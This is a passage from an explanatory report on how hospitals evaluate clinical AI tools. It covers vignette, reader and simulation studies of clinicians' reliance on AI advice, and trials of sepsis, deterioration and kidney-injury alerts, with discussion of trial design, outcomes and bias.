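A hospital can study some of these responses before it runs a trial. The cheapest method is a vignette experiment, in which clinicians read descriptions of patients and decide what they would do, with or without the tool's output. Researchers can give every clinician the same cases, change one thing at a time, and show clinicians bad advice without endangering patients.

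Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested how AI predictions affected the diagnoses of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's acute respiratory failure. Each clinician saw two cases without AI and then six with it. A standard model made the predictions for three of the six, and a model the researchers had deliberately biased made the other three. Half of the clinicians also got explanations in the form of images highlighting what the model had used.

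| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from the 73.0% baseline |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations did not significantly reduce the harm from the biased model, although some showed it relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

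Biased advice lowered accuracy about four times as much as good advice raised it. If those effects held in practice, a tool without explanations would lower average accuracy once it was biased for more than about a fifth of patients (2.9 ÷ (2.9 + 11.3)).

Participants in a vignette experiment are shown the advice and have nothing else to do, so these experiments can measure adherence but not use or execution. They also can't show whether patients would do better. Some don't even measure adherence. In *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, for example, physicians rated their confidence in a tool, and a doctor may rate a tool highly and still ignore it.

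### Reader studies

In a reader study, specialists interpret real scans or X-rays with and without the tool, and researchers compare both sets of answers with a reference standard. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports one with 227 radiologists and chest X-rays from 324 patients at Stanford. The radiologists read the X-rays with no other information, with AI predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. They gave the probability of each abnormality and said whether it needed treatment or follow-up. The reference standard was the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, so "accuracy" in this study means agreement with experts.

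Readers may remember cases they have already seen, but giving each reader different cases makes comparisons noisier. Agarwal and colleagues therefore used three designs.

| Design | Radiologists | What each one read | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repeats | 159 | 60 patients, 15 in each condition | Cannot show how the AI changes one person's view of one patient |
| Repeats after a gap | 33 | The same 60 patients in all four conditions, at least two weeks apart | Readers may remember a case |
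| Without AI, then with it | 35 | 50 patients, twice each | A second look could change the answer by itself |

The AI had an AUROC of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Showing them its predictions moved their estimates 18% closer to the AI's, but did not improve their average accuracy and made them about 4% slower. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, improved their accuracy slightly.

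The average combined helpful and harmful effects. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent and did harm when it was unsure. They also helped when radiologists were uncertain and did harm when radiologists had been correctly confident that there was no abnormality.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how a reader combines the two opinions:

log-odds of final estimate = *d* × log-odds from own reading + *b* × evidence from the AI

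An ideal reader sets both weights to 1 and counts only what the AI adds to their own reading. These radiologists gave the AI too little weight (*b* was smaller than *d*), which the paper calls automation neglect. They also treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own, although both were based on the same X-ray.

Suppose a radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the risk of disease at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4. The AI's output is based on the same shadow and would triple the odds if it were independent evidence. It adds nothing new, so the estimate should stay at 20%. A radiologist who treats the output as independent ends up at 43%. One who also gives it only half the weight that independent evidence would deserve ends up at 30%, which is still too high. Agarwal and colleagues show that giving the AI's output too little weight (automation neglect) could never make a radiologist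 worse off by itself, but treating it as independent (double counting) can.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), which reports a separate experiment and reanalyses the radiologists' data, also found that people give AI predictions too little weight. Wrong predictions can still mislead them. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI rating. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the AI was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Dratsch's readers saw a ready-made rating, whereas Agarwal's saw a list of probabilities, which may partly explain why the findings differ.

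Agarwal's AI model dates from 2019, and a newer one would probably be more accurate. But better predictions would not necessarily stop radiologists from counting the same shadow twice, so a hospital would need to repeat the test with its own tool. Reader studies also have the same limit as vignette studies, because the researchers ensure that every participant sees the output and nobody treats a patient.

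### Simulated shifts

A simulation puts the clinician in a realistic room with equipment and colleagues. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) describes a mock ward round with 38 intensive care physicians in London. Each physician assessed six simulated patients with sepsis, using a mannequin, a working monitor and a paper chart, while a researcher played the nurse. The physicians chose doses of fluids and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw an AI recommendation and chose again. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves, and gave extreme, unsafe doses in two of the six.

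Physicians changed their prescription in 46% of cases after seeing the tool's advice. They said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones if a machine were about to carry them out. The paper's abstract reports 92% instead of 83% because it also counts physicians who asked for a senior opinion.

Viewed as a test for unsafe advice, the physicians had a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 71%. In the study, a third of the recommendations were unsafe. If only one in 20 were, physicians with the same sensitivity and specificity would stop 317 of every 1,000 recommendations, but only about 42 of those would be unsafe, and eight or nine unsafe ones would get through. Physicians who rarely saw unsafe advice might also become less alert to it.

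The simulation showed behavior that a written case could not. Eye-tracking glasses worked for half of the physicians, who glanced at the AI screen 37% more often when the advice was unsafe but did not look more often at the AI's explanations or the patient's chart. The nurse, following a script, tried to talk each physician into accepting one unsafe recommendation, and two junior physicians changed their minds.

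But the physicians had no other patients waiting, and they made one decision per patient instead of adjusting treatment over several hours. The unsafe doses were also extreme enough for most clinicians to recognise. Festor and colleagues acknowledge these limits. The 83% is probably higher than it would be for subtler errors during a busy shift.

### Predicting nausea after surgery

How a tool presents its prediction can matter as much as the prediction itself. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* (Kappen, van Klei and colleagues) compares two studies of one tool at a hospital in Utrecht. The tool estimates a surgical patient's risk of nausea and vomiting after an anaesthetic, and anaesthetists can lower that risk with preventive drugs.

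In their first study, the researchers randomly assigned 79 anaesthetists, who treated about 12,000 patients, to see each patient's risk on screen during the operation or to work as usual. The screen showed the risk as a percentage, without advice. The drug averages below are calculated from the trial's percentages.

| Patients | Drugs per patient, usual care | Drugs per patient, risk shown | Nausea, usual care | Nausea, risk shown |
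|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest-risk tenth | 0.26 | 0.20 | 18% | 20% |
| Highest-risk tenth | 1.02 | 1.51 | 69% | 68% |
| All | 0.66 | 0.75 | 43% | 41% |

The anaesthetists who saw the risk matched their prescribing to it more closely, but their patients had no significant reduction in nausea. This is partly because patients received an average of only 0.09 extra drugs. If each drug cut the risk by about a quarter, as the researchers had assumed, that would lower nausea by about one percentage point, too little for even this trial to detect. The result is harder to explain in the tenth of patients at highest risk. They received an average of half an extra drug, which should have lowered their rate of nausea by about nine points, but it fell by one. The drugs may work less well in ordinary patients than in the trials that tested them.

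The control group had also been giving more drugs to higher-risk patients without the tool, which left less for the tool to improve. In interviews and a survey, anaesthetists described other obstacles. They usually made this decision by intuition, so using a percentage took effort, and the tool did not weigh the drugs' side effects for a particular patient.

For the second study, the team added a treatment recommendation to the percentage. *Impact of adding therapeutic recommendations to risk assessments from a prediction model* (Kappen, Vergouwe and colleagues, 2015) compared 1,483 patients before and after this change. Higher-risk patients got 0.5 more drugs each, and this time nausea fell, with an odds ratio of 0.60 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.83). That would lower a 50% risk to about 38%.

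The study was not randomised, so the recommendation may not explain all of this. Of the 42 participating senior anaesthetists, 34 had been in the earlier trial and had seen its results. The benefit also looks large for an average of half an extra drug per patient, which should cut a 50% risk to about 43%, although the margin of error includes that figure. Kappen and colleagues think the recommendation is the likely cause, because prescribing and nausea both changed most in high-risk patients.

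An evaluator who had measured only prescribing would have called both versions a success. Prescribing is quicker and cheaper to measure than patient outcomes, and if it doesn't change at all, a larger study has little point. But a change in prescribing does not guarantee that patients benefit.

### Should a tool recommend an action?

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) also found an advantage for direct advice. They gave 228 American critical care physicians six difficult sepsis decisions and one of three types of AI advice. In the records of 6,928 patients, the AI had done better than the original doctors overall, but much worse in complex cases like these. Physicians who got a simple recommendation chose the best treatment in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 42.9% for those who got a less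 prescriptive type of advice. Always following the recommendation would have led to the best treatment in 31.8% of decisions.

The researchers suggest that weak advice prompted physicians to reconsider their own assessment. However, 31.8% is the AI's score, so scoring higher shows that the physicians corrected the advice. It doesn't show that they did better than they would have without it.

Direct advice can also spread a tool's errors. In *Just Following AI Orders*, clinicians and members of the public decided whether to send medical help or the police to a mental health crisis. Their decisions showed no racial bias without advice, but a biased algorithm's recommendations swayed both groups. Recommendations are probably more suitable for a well-tested tool and a routine, low-risk action, such as giving an anti-nausea drug, than for a tool whose errors fall on one group of patients.

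Clinicians may also resent advice that they don't need. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* found more friction when AI advised critical care clinicians on standard steps, such as giving fluids for low blood pressure, than on decisions that left more to their judgement, such as how much fluid to give. Showing them what other doctors had done led many to question their first choice.

### Testing the clinician and the tool together

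Many studies report whether a tool or clinicians are more accurate, which helps a hospital decide whether the tool could take over some cases. Agarwal and colleagues used their data this way and concluded that most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, at least until radiologists get better at combining the AI's output with their own judgment.

A hospital that plans to give the tool's output to its staff needs to compare staff who have the tool with staff who don't, because the tool's accuracy alone doesn't show how well staff will perform with it. The AI that outperformed 78% of radiologists did not make radiologists more accurate, and the physicians in Sivaraman's experiment did far better than the advice they received.

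The hypothetical hospital could start with the alerts it saved during its silent test. It could show each nurse 40 of them as they would have appeared, with the patient's record at that moment, and ask what the nurse would do. It could also show each nurse 40 other patients with the alert hidden, and swap the two sets between nurses so that each patient appears both ways.

At a PPV of 13.4%, only about five of a nurse's 40 alerts would be true. To get a better measure of how nurses respond to true alerts, it is safer for the hospital to recruit more nurses than to raise the proportion of true alerts, because nurses who find sepsis behind every second alert will probably take the next one more seriously than nurses who find it behind one in seven or eight. The hospital could then repeat the exercise with a few nurses in the middle of a simulated night shift, with other patients to look after,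 to see how many alerts they notice.

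## Trials of whether the tool improves care

A simulated shift can show whether nurses notice an alert and what they decide to do, but it does not change any patient's treatment. Finding out whether patients do better requires an impact study, which compares care or outcomes with and without the tool in use. Such studies are rare. The review *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention in Emergency Care* covered 11 studies of machine learning sepsis alerts, only three of which measured clinical outcomes. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) searched five databases for studies comparing AI tools in live use with ordinary care. It excluded simple rule-based scores and found nine studies, six of them randomised.

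### Choosing a design

| Design | What the researchers do | When it fits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomise patients | Show the output for a random half of patients | Staff learn nothing from one patient's output that they could use on the next | Staff treat the comparison group differently too |
| Randomise clinicians | Give the tool to a random half of clinicians or teams | One person or team makes the decision | Clinicians share patients and advice |
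| Randomise wards | Switch the tool on in a random half of wards | The tool comes with training or needs teamwork | The wards differ, especially if there are few |
| Stepped wedge | Switch every ward on, in random order | The hospital will adopt the tool everywhere anyway | Patients and care change during the rollout |
| Before and after | Switch the tool on everywhere and compare with earlier patients | Nobody can hold back a comparison group | Anything else that changed gets the credit |
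| Regression discontinuity | Compare patients just above and just below the alert threshold | Staff respond differently only above the threshold | The result covers only patients near the threshold |
| Emulated trial | Use existing records to imitate a trial | Similar patients received different care | The records omit some reasons for the difference |

Randomising patients is the simplest design, but in a trial of an alert the same staff treat both groups, and what they learn from the alerts can change how they treat patients without them. Suppose patients at a hospital wait three hours for antibiotics without any alerts and two hours with them. After a few weeks of answering alerts, nurses start looking for the same signs in every patient, and patients whose alerts stay hidden wait only two and a half hours. The measured reduction would be 30 minutes, when the true reduction is an hour.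 Researchers call this contamination. Contamination can also make a tool look better than it is, if nurses come to rely on alerts and check patients without them less often.

Contamination should be a smaller problem when the tool detects something that staff can't learn to see. One of the trials that Taj and colleagues reviewed tested a model that uses an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate a patient's risk of death. Researchers in Taiwan randomised 15,965 patients into two groups, and the patients' 39 doctors saw the model's warnings for only one group. A warning about one patient's ECG probably doesn't teach a doctor to read the next patient's differently.

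Randomising whole wards reduces contamination, but the trial needs more patients. Patients on the same ward share staff and routines, so their outcomes tend to be alike, and each extra patient adds less information. The number of patients has to grow by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC

where *m* is the number of patients per ward and ICC, the intracluster correlation, is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between wards. With 100 patients per ward and an ICC of 0.01, the factor is 1.99, so the trial needs about twice as many patients.

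In a stepped-wedge trial, every ward starts without the tool and ends with it. With three groups of wards, the schedule could be:

| Wards | Months 1–2 | Months 3–4 | Months 5–6 | Months 7–8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Hidden | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| Group B | Hidden | Hidden | Visible | Visible |
| Group C | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Visible |

The visible alerts fall mostly in the later months. If months 7 and 8 are in winter, when more patients die, simply comparing all the visible months with all the hidden ones would make the alert look harmful. The analysis therefore has to adjust for time, mainly by comparing wards with and without the alert in the same months, which this schedule allows only in months 3 to 6.

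### Choosing outcomes

Death is the most important outcome, but a single hospital can rarely measure a tool's effect on it. The invented hospital's alert would avert about 1.4 deaths a year if staff reviewed every flag. If 45 of the hospital's 300 sepsis patients each year (15%) would otherwise die, the alert would lower their death rate by about half a percentage point. A trial with the usual 80% chance of detecting that difference would need about 170,000 patients with sepsis, and the hospital would take almost 600 years to enroll them.

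A trial needs far fewer patients to detect a change in process outcomes, such as the time to antibiotics, than in patient outcomes. Process outcomes also show whether the alert changed care, but faster treatment does not always help the patient, so a trial should record patient outcomes as well. It should also measure harms, such as side effects of unnecessary antibiotics, and workload. For the sepsis tool COMPOSER, Taj and colleagues report 1.65 alerts per nurse per month.

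The choice of which patients to count is just as important, because an alert can change who gets a diagnosis. Suppose the hospital's alert leads doctors to take cultures from 60 mildly ill patients and give them antibiotics, so that these patients now meet the definition of sepsis. All of them would have recovered anyway. The sepsis death rate falls from 15% (45 of 300) to 12.5% (45 of 360), even though the alert has saved nobody. Counting deaths among all admissions avoids this problem but makes any real effect harder to see.

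Researchers also need to decide in advance whether a rise or a fall in an outcome counts as an improvement. For example, a rapid response team is a group of critical care staff who come to the bedside when a ward patient gets worse. In some studies, a call to the team counts as a bad outcome because the patient has deteriorated, while in others it counts as a sign that the alert is working.

### A randomised test of Epic's first sepsis model

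Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*, randomised emergency department patients at MetroHealth in Cleveland between August and December 2019. In one group, when a patient's sepsis score crossed a threshold, a flag appeared in the record and the department's pharmacist got a message. The other group received standard care. Contagion's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* reports that the score came from Epic's sepsis model, and that the software silenced alerts for the standard-care group but recorded when they would have fired.

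| | Flag and pharmacist message | Standard care |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 285 | 313 |
| Median time from arrival to antibiotics | 2.3 hours | 3.0 hours |
| Median days alive and out of hospital, of the next 28 | 24.1 | 22.5 |

Both differences were statistically significant, and the two groups received similar amounts of fluids and antibiotics. Any lessons that doctors carried over to the standard-care group would have narrowed the difference in antibiotic times, so contamination probably doesn't explain that difference.

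The difference in days out of hospital is harder to believe. A day and a half is a large gain from getting antibiotics 42 minutes sooner, and with 598 patients at one hospital, chance could account for part of it. The trial also cannot separate the effect of the flag from that of the pharmacist. Tarabichi told Contagion that the pharmacists valued the system most, because they felt more connected to the doctors' decisions.

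### The Saudi ward-screening trial

The SCREEN trial tested a much simpler tool on a much larger scale. Yaseen Arabi and colleagues ran it in five hospitals in Saudi Arabia from October 2019 to July 2021 and published the results in *JAMA*. The alert used qSOFA, a score that gives one point each for fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. It went off when a patient had two points within 12 hours, then guided the nurses and doctors who saw it through an assessment for sepsis and suggested tests and treatment.

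*Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial of Electronic Early Notification of sepsis* describes a trial in which researchers divided 45 wards into nine groups of five. Every two months, one more group switched from silent to visible alerts. Critical Care Reviews, a website that appraises trials, reports the results for 60,055 admissions to 43 wards.

| Outcome | Alerts visible | Alerts hidden | Difference after adjustment |
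|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital within 90 days | 3.2% | 3.1% | 15% lower risk |
| Drugs to raise blood pressure | 2.9% | 2.8% | 14% lower risk |
| Emergency call for cardiac arrest or similar collapse | 1.0% | 0.6% | 24% higher odds |
| New dialysis or similar kidney support | 4.5% | 3.6% | 20% higher odds |
| New *C. difficile* infection | 0.6% | 0.5% | 30% higher odds |

The death rates were almost identical before adjustment, so the benefit depends entirely on the statistical model. Adjusting was reasonable because patients with visible alerts came mostly from later in the trial, when Covid-19 was more common. On admission, 11.8% of them had Covid-19, compared with 5.2% of the others, and more had weakened immune systems. A sicker group with the same death rate could well have benefited from the alert.

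The size of the benefit is less plausible. The adjusted result amounts to one death averted for every 206 patients screened, or about 143 among the 29,442 in the visible-alert group. Any benefit must have come mainly through the 4,299 patients in that group who set off an alert. Of these, 80.8% started new antibiotics on the ward, against 72.2% of the patients who set off a hidden alert, a difference of about 370 patients. If the extra antibiotics accounted for the whole benefit, they averted one death for every two or three patients who received them. Earlier treatment of the other patients may account for some of the effect, but the true benefit is probably smaller than 15%.

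Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really* argues that the trial should not change what hospitals do, partly because it counted only deaths in hospital. Patients with visible alerts went home slightly sooner, so some of their deaths may have happened after discharge. The article mistakenly reports an unadjusted benefit of one death averted per 1,000 patients, when the unadjusted death rate was slightly higher with the alert. It praises the design, which turned an already planned rollout into a trial by randomising the order.

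*Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a review of nursing research, describes a stepped-wedge trial by Scott and colleagues of an alert for septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis. With the alert, 39.0% of patients received early treatment, compared with 38.9% without it. The alert made no material difference to shock or to the time to antibiotics.

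### Sepsis studies without randomisation

TREWS, a machine learning sepsis alert from Johns Hopkins University, has some of the best-known results. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that the alert had a sensitivity of 82% and that staff confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. Taj and colleagues describe a study by Adams and colleagues (2022) that monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals and analysed 6,877 with sepsis whom the alert had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the other patients analysed.

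Every patient in this comparison had an alert, so it estimates the value of a quick response and can't show what would have happened without TREWS. Even that estimate is uncertain, because a clinician may confirm an alert quickly when the signs are obvious or the ward is quiet, and either could help the patient survive. Taj and colleagues judged the study to be at serious risk of bias for this reason.

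An emulated trial would reduce the problem by starting from a question that a real trial could answer, such as whether to use TREWS or usual care for patients who cross the threshold. The evaluator would then look for similar patients at hospitals without the tool and follow both groups from the moment they crossed the threshold.

*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary, contrasts TREWS with the first Epic Sepsis Model and calls the TREWS study a trial that showed lower mortality, but that study was not randomised. Of the two tools, only Epic's model has a randomised result in its favour, although its record on accuracy is weaker.

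COMPOSER, a deep learning model that alerts nurses in two American emergency departments, has stronger evidence than TREWS in one respect, because its study compared care with and without the tool. Boussina and colleagues (2024) studied 6,217 patients with sepsis from before and after its launch. They used the earlier patients to estimate what the death rate among the later ones would have been if nothing had changed. The actual rate was 1.9 percentage points lower than this estimate (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), a relative fall of 17%. Antibiotics came faster only when nurses responded to the alert by saying they would notify a doctor immediately, which suggests that the alert had some effect.

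However, the study had no comparison hospital, so another improvement at the same time could explain the result. It also counted only patients who met the Sepsis-3 definition, so extra cultures and antibiotics for milder cases would have lowered the death rate, as in the example of the 60 mildly ill patients.

*Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* used a similar method for Epic's sepsis model in one health system. It compared 86,884 hospital encounters from before staff could see the scores with 14,254 from the four months afterwards. In the later period, 1.21% of patients died, compared with the 1.82% predicted by a model trained on the earlier patients.

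Deaths fell by a third among all patients, most of whom presumably did not have sepsis, and one sepsis alert is very unlikely to have caused that. The earlier period included the worst of the winter, while the later one ran only from late August to late December. Encounters also dropped from about 195 a day to about 111, so the two periods may have covered different kinds of patients. The study's figures do not justify its conclusion that the tool is safe and effective.

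### Deterioration alerts and the teams that answer them

Many hospitals use alerts that warn of any serious decline in a patient's condition. In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (2024; published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025), Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues tested one such alert at two large American health systems. They randomised hospital units to either usual care or a display that showed each patient's risk as low, increased or high. The trial lasted a year and covered 60,893 hospital encounters.

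NEJM Journal Watch, which summarises medical research for doctors, reports that 0.55% of patients died in the units with CONCERN and 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. After adjustment, the risk of death was 36% lower with CONCERN. The abstract reports that stays were 11.2% shorter, but its adjusted ratio of 0.914 implies 8.6%.

Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* explains that CONCERN uses how often and when nurses assess a patient, because worried nurses check more often. An evaluator testing whether a tool works before clinicians recognize a problem would try to remove this kind of information. A nurse would learn little from an alert that reflects the nurse's own worry, but a doctor who has not seen the patient since the morning might learn a lot. This is presumably how CONCERN could help even if it never detected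 anything before the nurses did.

The trial also shows how hard it is to choose outcomes in advance. Its protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support Early Warning System*, lists unexpected transfers to intensive care among the outcomes the researchers hoped to reduce. These transfers rose by 25%, while deaths fell. The extra transfers may partly explain why fewer patients died.

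Other deterioration alerts came with a team to respond to them, which makes it harder to tell how much the alert itself contributed to the results. For the Advance Alert Monitor, the hourly score discussed earlier, nurses at a remote centre reviewed the scores and contacted rapid response teams. Escobar and colleagues (2020) studied 19 hospitals, comparing those that had started using it with those that had not yet started. Taj and colleagues report a 16% lower risk of death within 30 days of an alert, based on 43,949 hospital stays. The hospitals did not start in random order, so the early ones may have been better staffed.

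The Epic Deterioration Index has produced similar results. RWJBarnabas Health (2026), a New Jersey hospital group, describes a study in which Nahass, Hanna and colleagues followed 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. The software automatically notified the rapid response team when a patient reached the highest risk category. According to *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool* in Becker's Hospital Review, this category starts at a score of 60, and the group chose to alert the team rather than the bedside nurse or the patient's main doctor.

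Deaths among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the launch. This is a 24% fall in the odds of death, but the adjusted fall was 18%, so patients after the launch were probably somewhat less ill already. The adjustment may not have removed all of this difference. For example, if trained staff took vital signs more often, a larger number of mildly ill patients could have briefly reached the highest risk category.

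The team visited 37.5% of high-risk patients after the launch, up from 25.3%, and transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. The researchers credit the combination of staff education, alerts and automatic notifications. One of them, Stephen O'Mahony, said the benefit came from "the partnership around the algorithm".

Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, studied the same index with a regression discontinuity design. They used records of 9,938 patients in four general medical units at one hospital, where a score above a threshold led to an alert and a joint discussion between nurse and doctor. Patients just above and just below the threshold are about equally ill, so a sudden change in outcomes there suggests that the alert had an effect. Escalations fell by 10.4 percentage points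 at the threshold.

Escalations included calls to the rapid response team, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests. In New Jersey, staff saw more calls to the team as a sign that the programme was working, whereas here fewer calls counted as a success. Both could be right, because the nurse and doctor may have dealt with the problem themselves. But they may also have been less likely to call the team after discussing the patient, and the combined outcome can't show which happened.

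To separate the effect of an alert from that of the team, a trial would need four groups of wards, one with neither, one with only the alert, one with only the team, and one with both. *Incorporating a real-time automatic alerting system based on electronic medical records could improve rapid response systems* covers three of these conditions, one after another, in the surgical wards of a university hospital.

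| Period | Rapid response team | Automatic alerts |
|---|---|---|
| January 2013 to July 2015 | No | No |
| August 2015 to November 2016 | Yes | No |
| December 2016 to December 2017 | Yes | Yes |

Deaths fell from 15.1 to 12.9 per 1,000 admissions after the team started. When the hospital added automatic alerts, calls to the team rose from 14.4 to 26.3 per 1,000 admissions, but the death rate stayed about the same. This suggests that most of the benefit came from the team, although care may have changed in other ways over the five years. The alerts may still have helped, since outcomes improved among patients who went to intensive care unexpectedly after a call.

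Bailey and colleagues (2013) tested the fourth combination, alerts without a new team, in a trial of 19,116 patients. They sent the alerts to the nurse manager for patients in one group but not the other, and found no difference in deaths or transfers to intensive care. *Predicting Patient Deterioration*, a review, reports that the alerts were highly specific for both outcomes.

Combined interventions are common in older research too. *Impact of manual sepsis screening in hospitalized adult patients* reviewed 17 studies of screening by nurses. In 11 of them, the hospital had introduced another change at the same time, often a new sepsis protocol. A hospital that copies only the screening may not get the same result.

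*Effects of Real-Time Automated Clinical Deterioration Alert and Trigger Systems on Clinical Outcomes* (Chua, Azimirad and Chia, 2025) pooled the evidence on automated ward alerts from 18 studies. Only two were randomised, and 15 were before-and-after comparisons. Among patients who met the alert threshold, the risk of death was 20% lower with alerts, but the confidence interval ran from 38% lower to 5% higher.

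### Does accuracy predict benefit?

The MetroHealth trial is the best evidence that a tool with weak accuracy can still help. The first Epic Sepsis Model had an AUROC of 0.63 at Michigan, yet it sped up antibiotics in Cleveland. Tarabichi told Contagion that a validation tests how well the model does, while a trial tests whether a doctor does better with it. The trial doesn't prove that the Michigan team was wrong about its own hospital. The model may have ranked patients better in Cleveland, and the emergency department there had plenty of room to improve because the median wait for antibiotics was three hours.

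Strong accuracy does not guarantee much improvement in care either. Taj and colleagues describe a trial by Kijpaisalratana and colleagues (2024) of a sepsis model with an AUROC of 0.93 in a Thai emergency department. The researchers randomised shifts, which covered 574 patients with sepsis. The model's alerts cut the median time to antibiotics from 50 minutes to 46, a tenth of the improvement in Cleveland. The comparison group already received a rule-based alert and fast treatment, so even a perfect model could not have saved much time.

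Alerts for acute kidney injury are an even clearer case. In this condition, the kidneys suddenly work less well, and a waste product called creatinine builds up in the blood. Doctors diagnose the condition largely from this rise, and the alert applies the same rule to the same blood results, so it can hardly be wrong about which patients meet the definition.

*Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Patients whose doctors got alerts were no less likely to die. Their kidney injury was less likely to worsen, but they had more dialysis and saw kidney specialists more often.

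*Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults With Acute Kidney Injury* notes that seven of ten non-randomised studies had found better patient outcomes, while three randomised trials suggested less benefit and sometimes harm. In a 2015 trial by Wilson and colleagues, surgical patients with alerts had more dialysis. In a 2021 trial that Wilson's team ran at six American hospitals, patients in the non-teaching hospitals were more likely to die if their doctors got alerts. That result comes from a subgroup, so it could be due to chance, but nobody would have predicted it from the alert's accuracy.

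One explanation is that an alert about kidney injury doesn't include treatment instructions. *Impact of an Electronic Alert in Combination with a Care Bundle on the Outcomes of Acute Kidney Injury* argues that alerts alone may be ineffective, and cites better results where hospitals combined them with a set of treatment steps and staff training. But the studies behind this view have the same problem as those of rapid response teams, because the treatment steps and training might have worked without the alert.

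An accurate ECG model can also change diagnosis without changing survival. In a Taiwanese trial of 13,631 patients, reviewed by Taj and colleagues, Tsai and colleagues (2025) alerted hospital doctors when an ECG suggested a weak heart. New diagnoses rose from 1.1% to 1.5%, but deaths within 30 days were the same. A month may be too short to see a benefit, and Taj and colleagues rated the trial at high risk of bias, partly because the researchers had changed its main outcome. In the other Taiwanese ECG trial, which warned doctors about patients at high risk of death, fewer patients died within 90 days (3.6% against 4.3%).

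Reported reductions in deaths are similar across very different tools. The studies used different measures, but the reductions were 15% in the Saudi trial, 16% for the Advance Alert Monitor, 17% for COMPOSER, 18% in New Jersey and 19% for TREWS. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a meta-analysis, also found a 19% reduction. The tools range from a three-item score to a deep learning model with an AUROC of about 0.94. If accuracy were the main cause of the benefit, the more accurate models should have saved more lives. The benefit may instead come from what the programmes share, such as training and faster responses. The studies may also share a bias, since hospitals that introduce alerts are often improving in other ways.

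Some accuracy is still necessary, because an alert that never flags the right patients can't help them. But above a fairly low minimum, trial results seem to depend more on how slow care was beforehand, who gets the alert, and whether that person can do anything useful about it.

### Does every tool need a trial?

There are good reasons not to require a trial for every tool. Hospitals use too many tools to test them all this way, and most tools will have effects so small that only very large trials could detect them. Trials are also slow, and a developer may replace the model before the results are published. The Saudi researchers finished following patients in October 2021, and their paper appeared in the printed journal in March 2025. Epic released a second version of its sepsis model within a few years of the MetroHealth trial.

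The cost of a trial depends heavily on its design. MetroHealth ran its trial in an ordinary emergency department in five months, using software to hide the alerts for some patients and hospital records to measure outcomes. Rapid randomised quality improvement projects like this still cost money, and Tarabichi himself recommends a randomised study only "if you can afford it". But once a hospital has built an alert, hiding it for some patients adds little to the cost. A stepped-wedge trial introduces the tool in stages until every ward has it, and hospitals often have to stagger the rollout anyway because they can't train all their wards at once.

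Trials can remain useful despite model updates. Many health care organisations were still using Epic's first version almost six years after the MetroHealth trial. A trial also tests the response to an alert, which may stay the same when the model changes. If an update flags mostly the same patients at about the same time, a silent comparison of the two versions may be enough. If it flags very different patients, the hospital can randomise between the old and new versions.

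Another reply is to reserve trials for high-risk uses. A tool that leads staff to withhold treatment should be tested in a trial before it is used, as the example of pneumonia and asthma showed. An alert that leads straight to antibiotics probably should be too. For the invented hospital's morning watchlist, a silent test and a comparison with the sepsis nurse's own list might be enough, since an error would mainly lead to some extra checks.

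Risk is hard to judge in advance. The kidney trials found more dialysis in one group of patients and more deaths in another, even though a message about a blood result seems harmless. A hospital that skips the trial therefore still needs to watch for harms, including unexpected ones.

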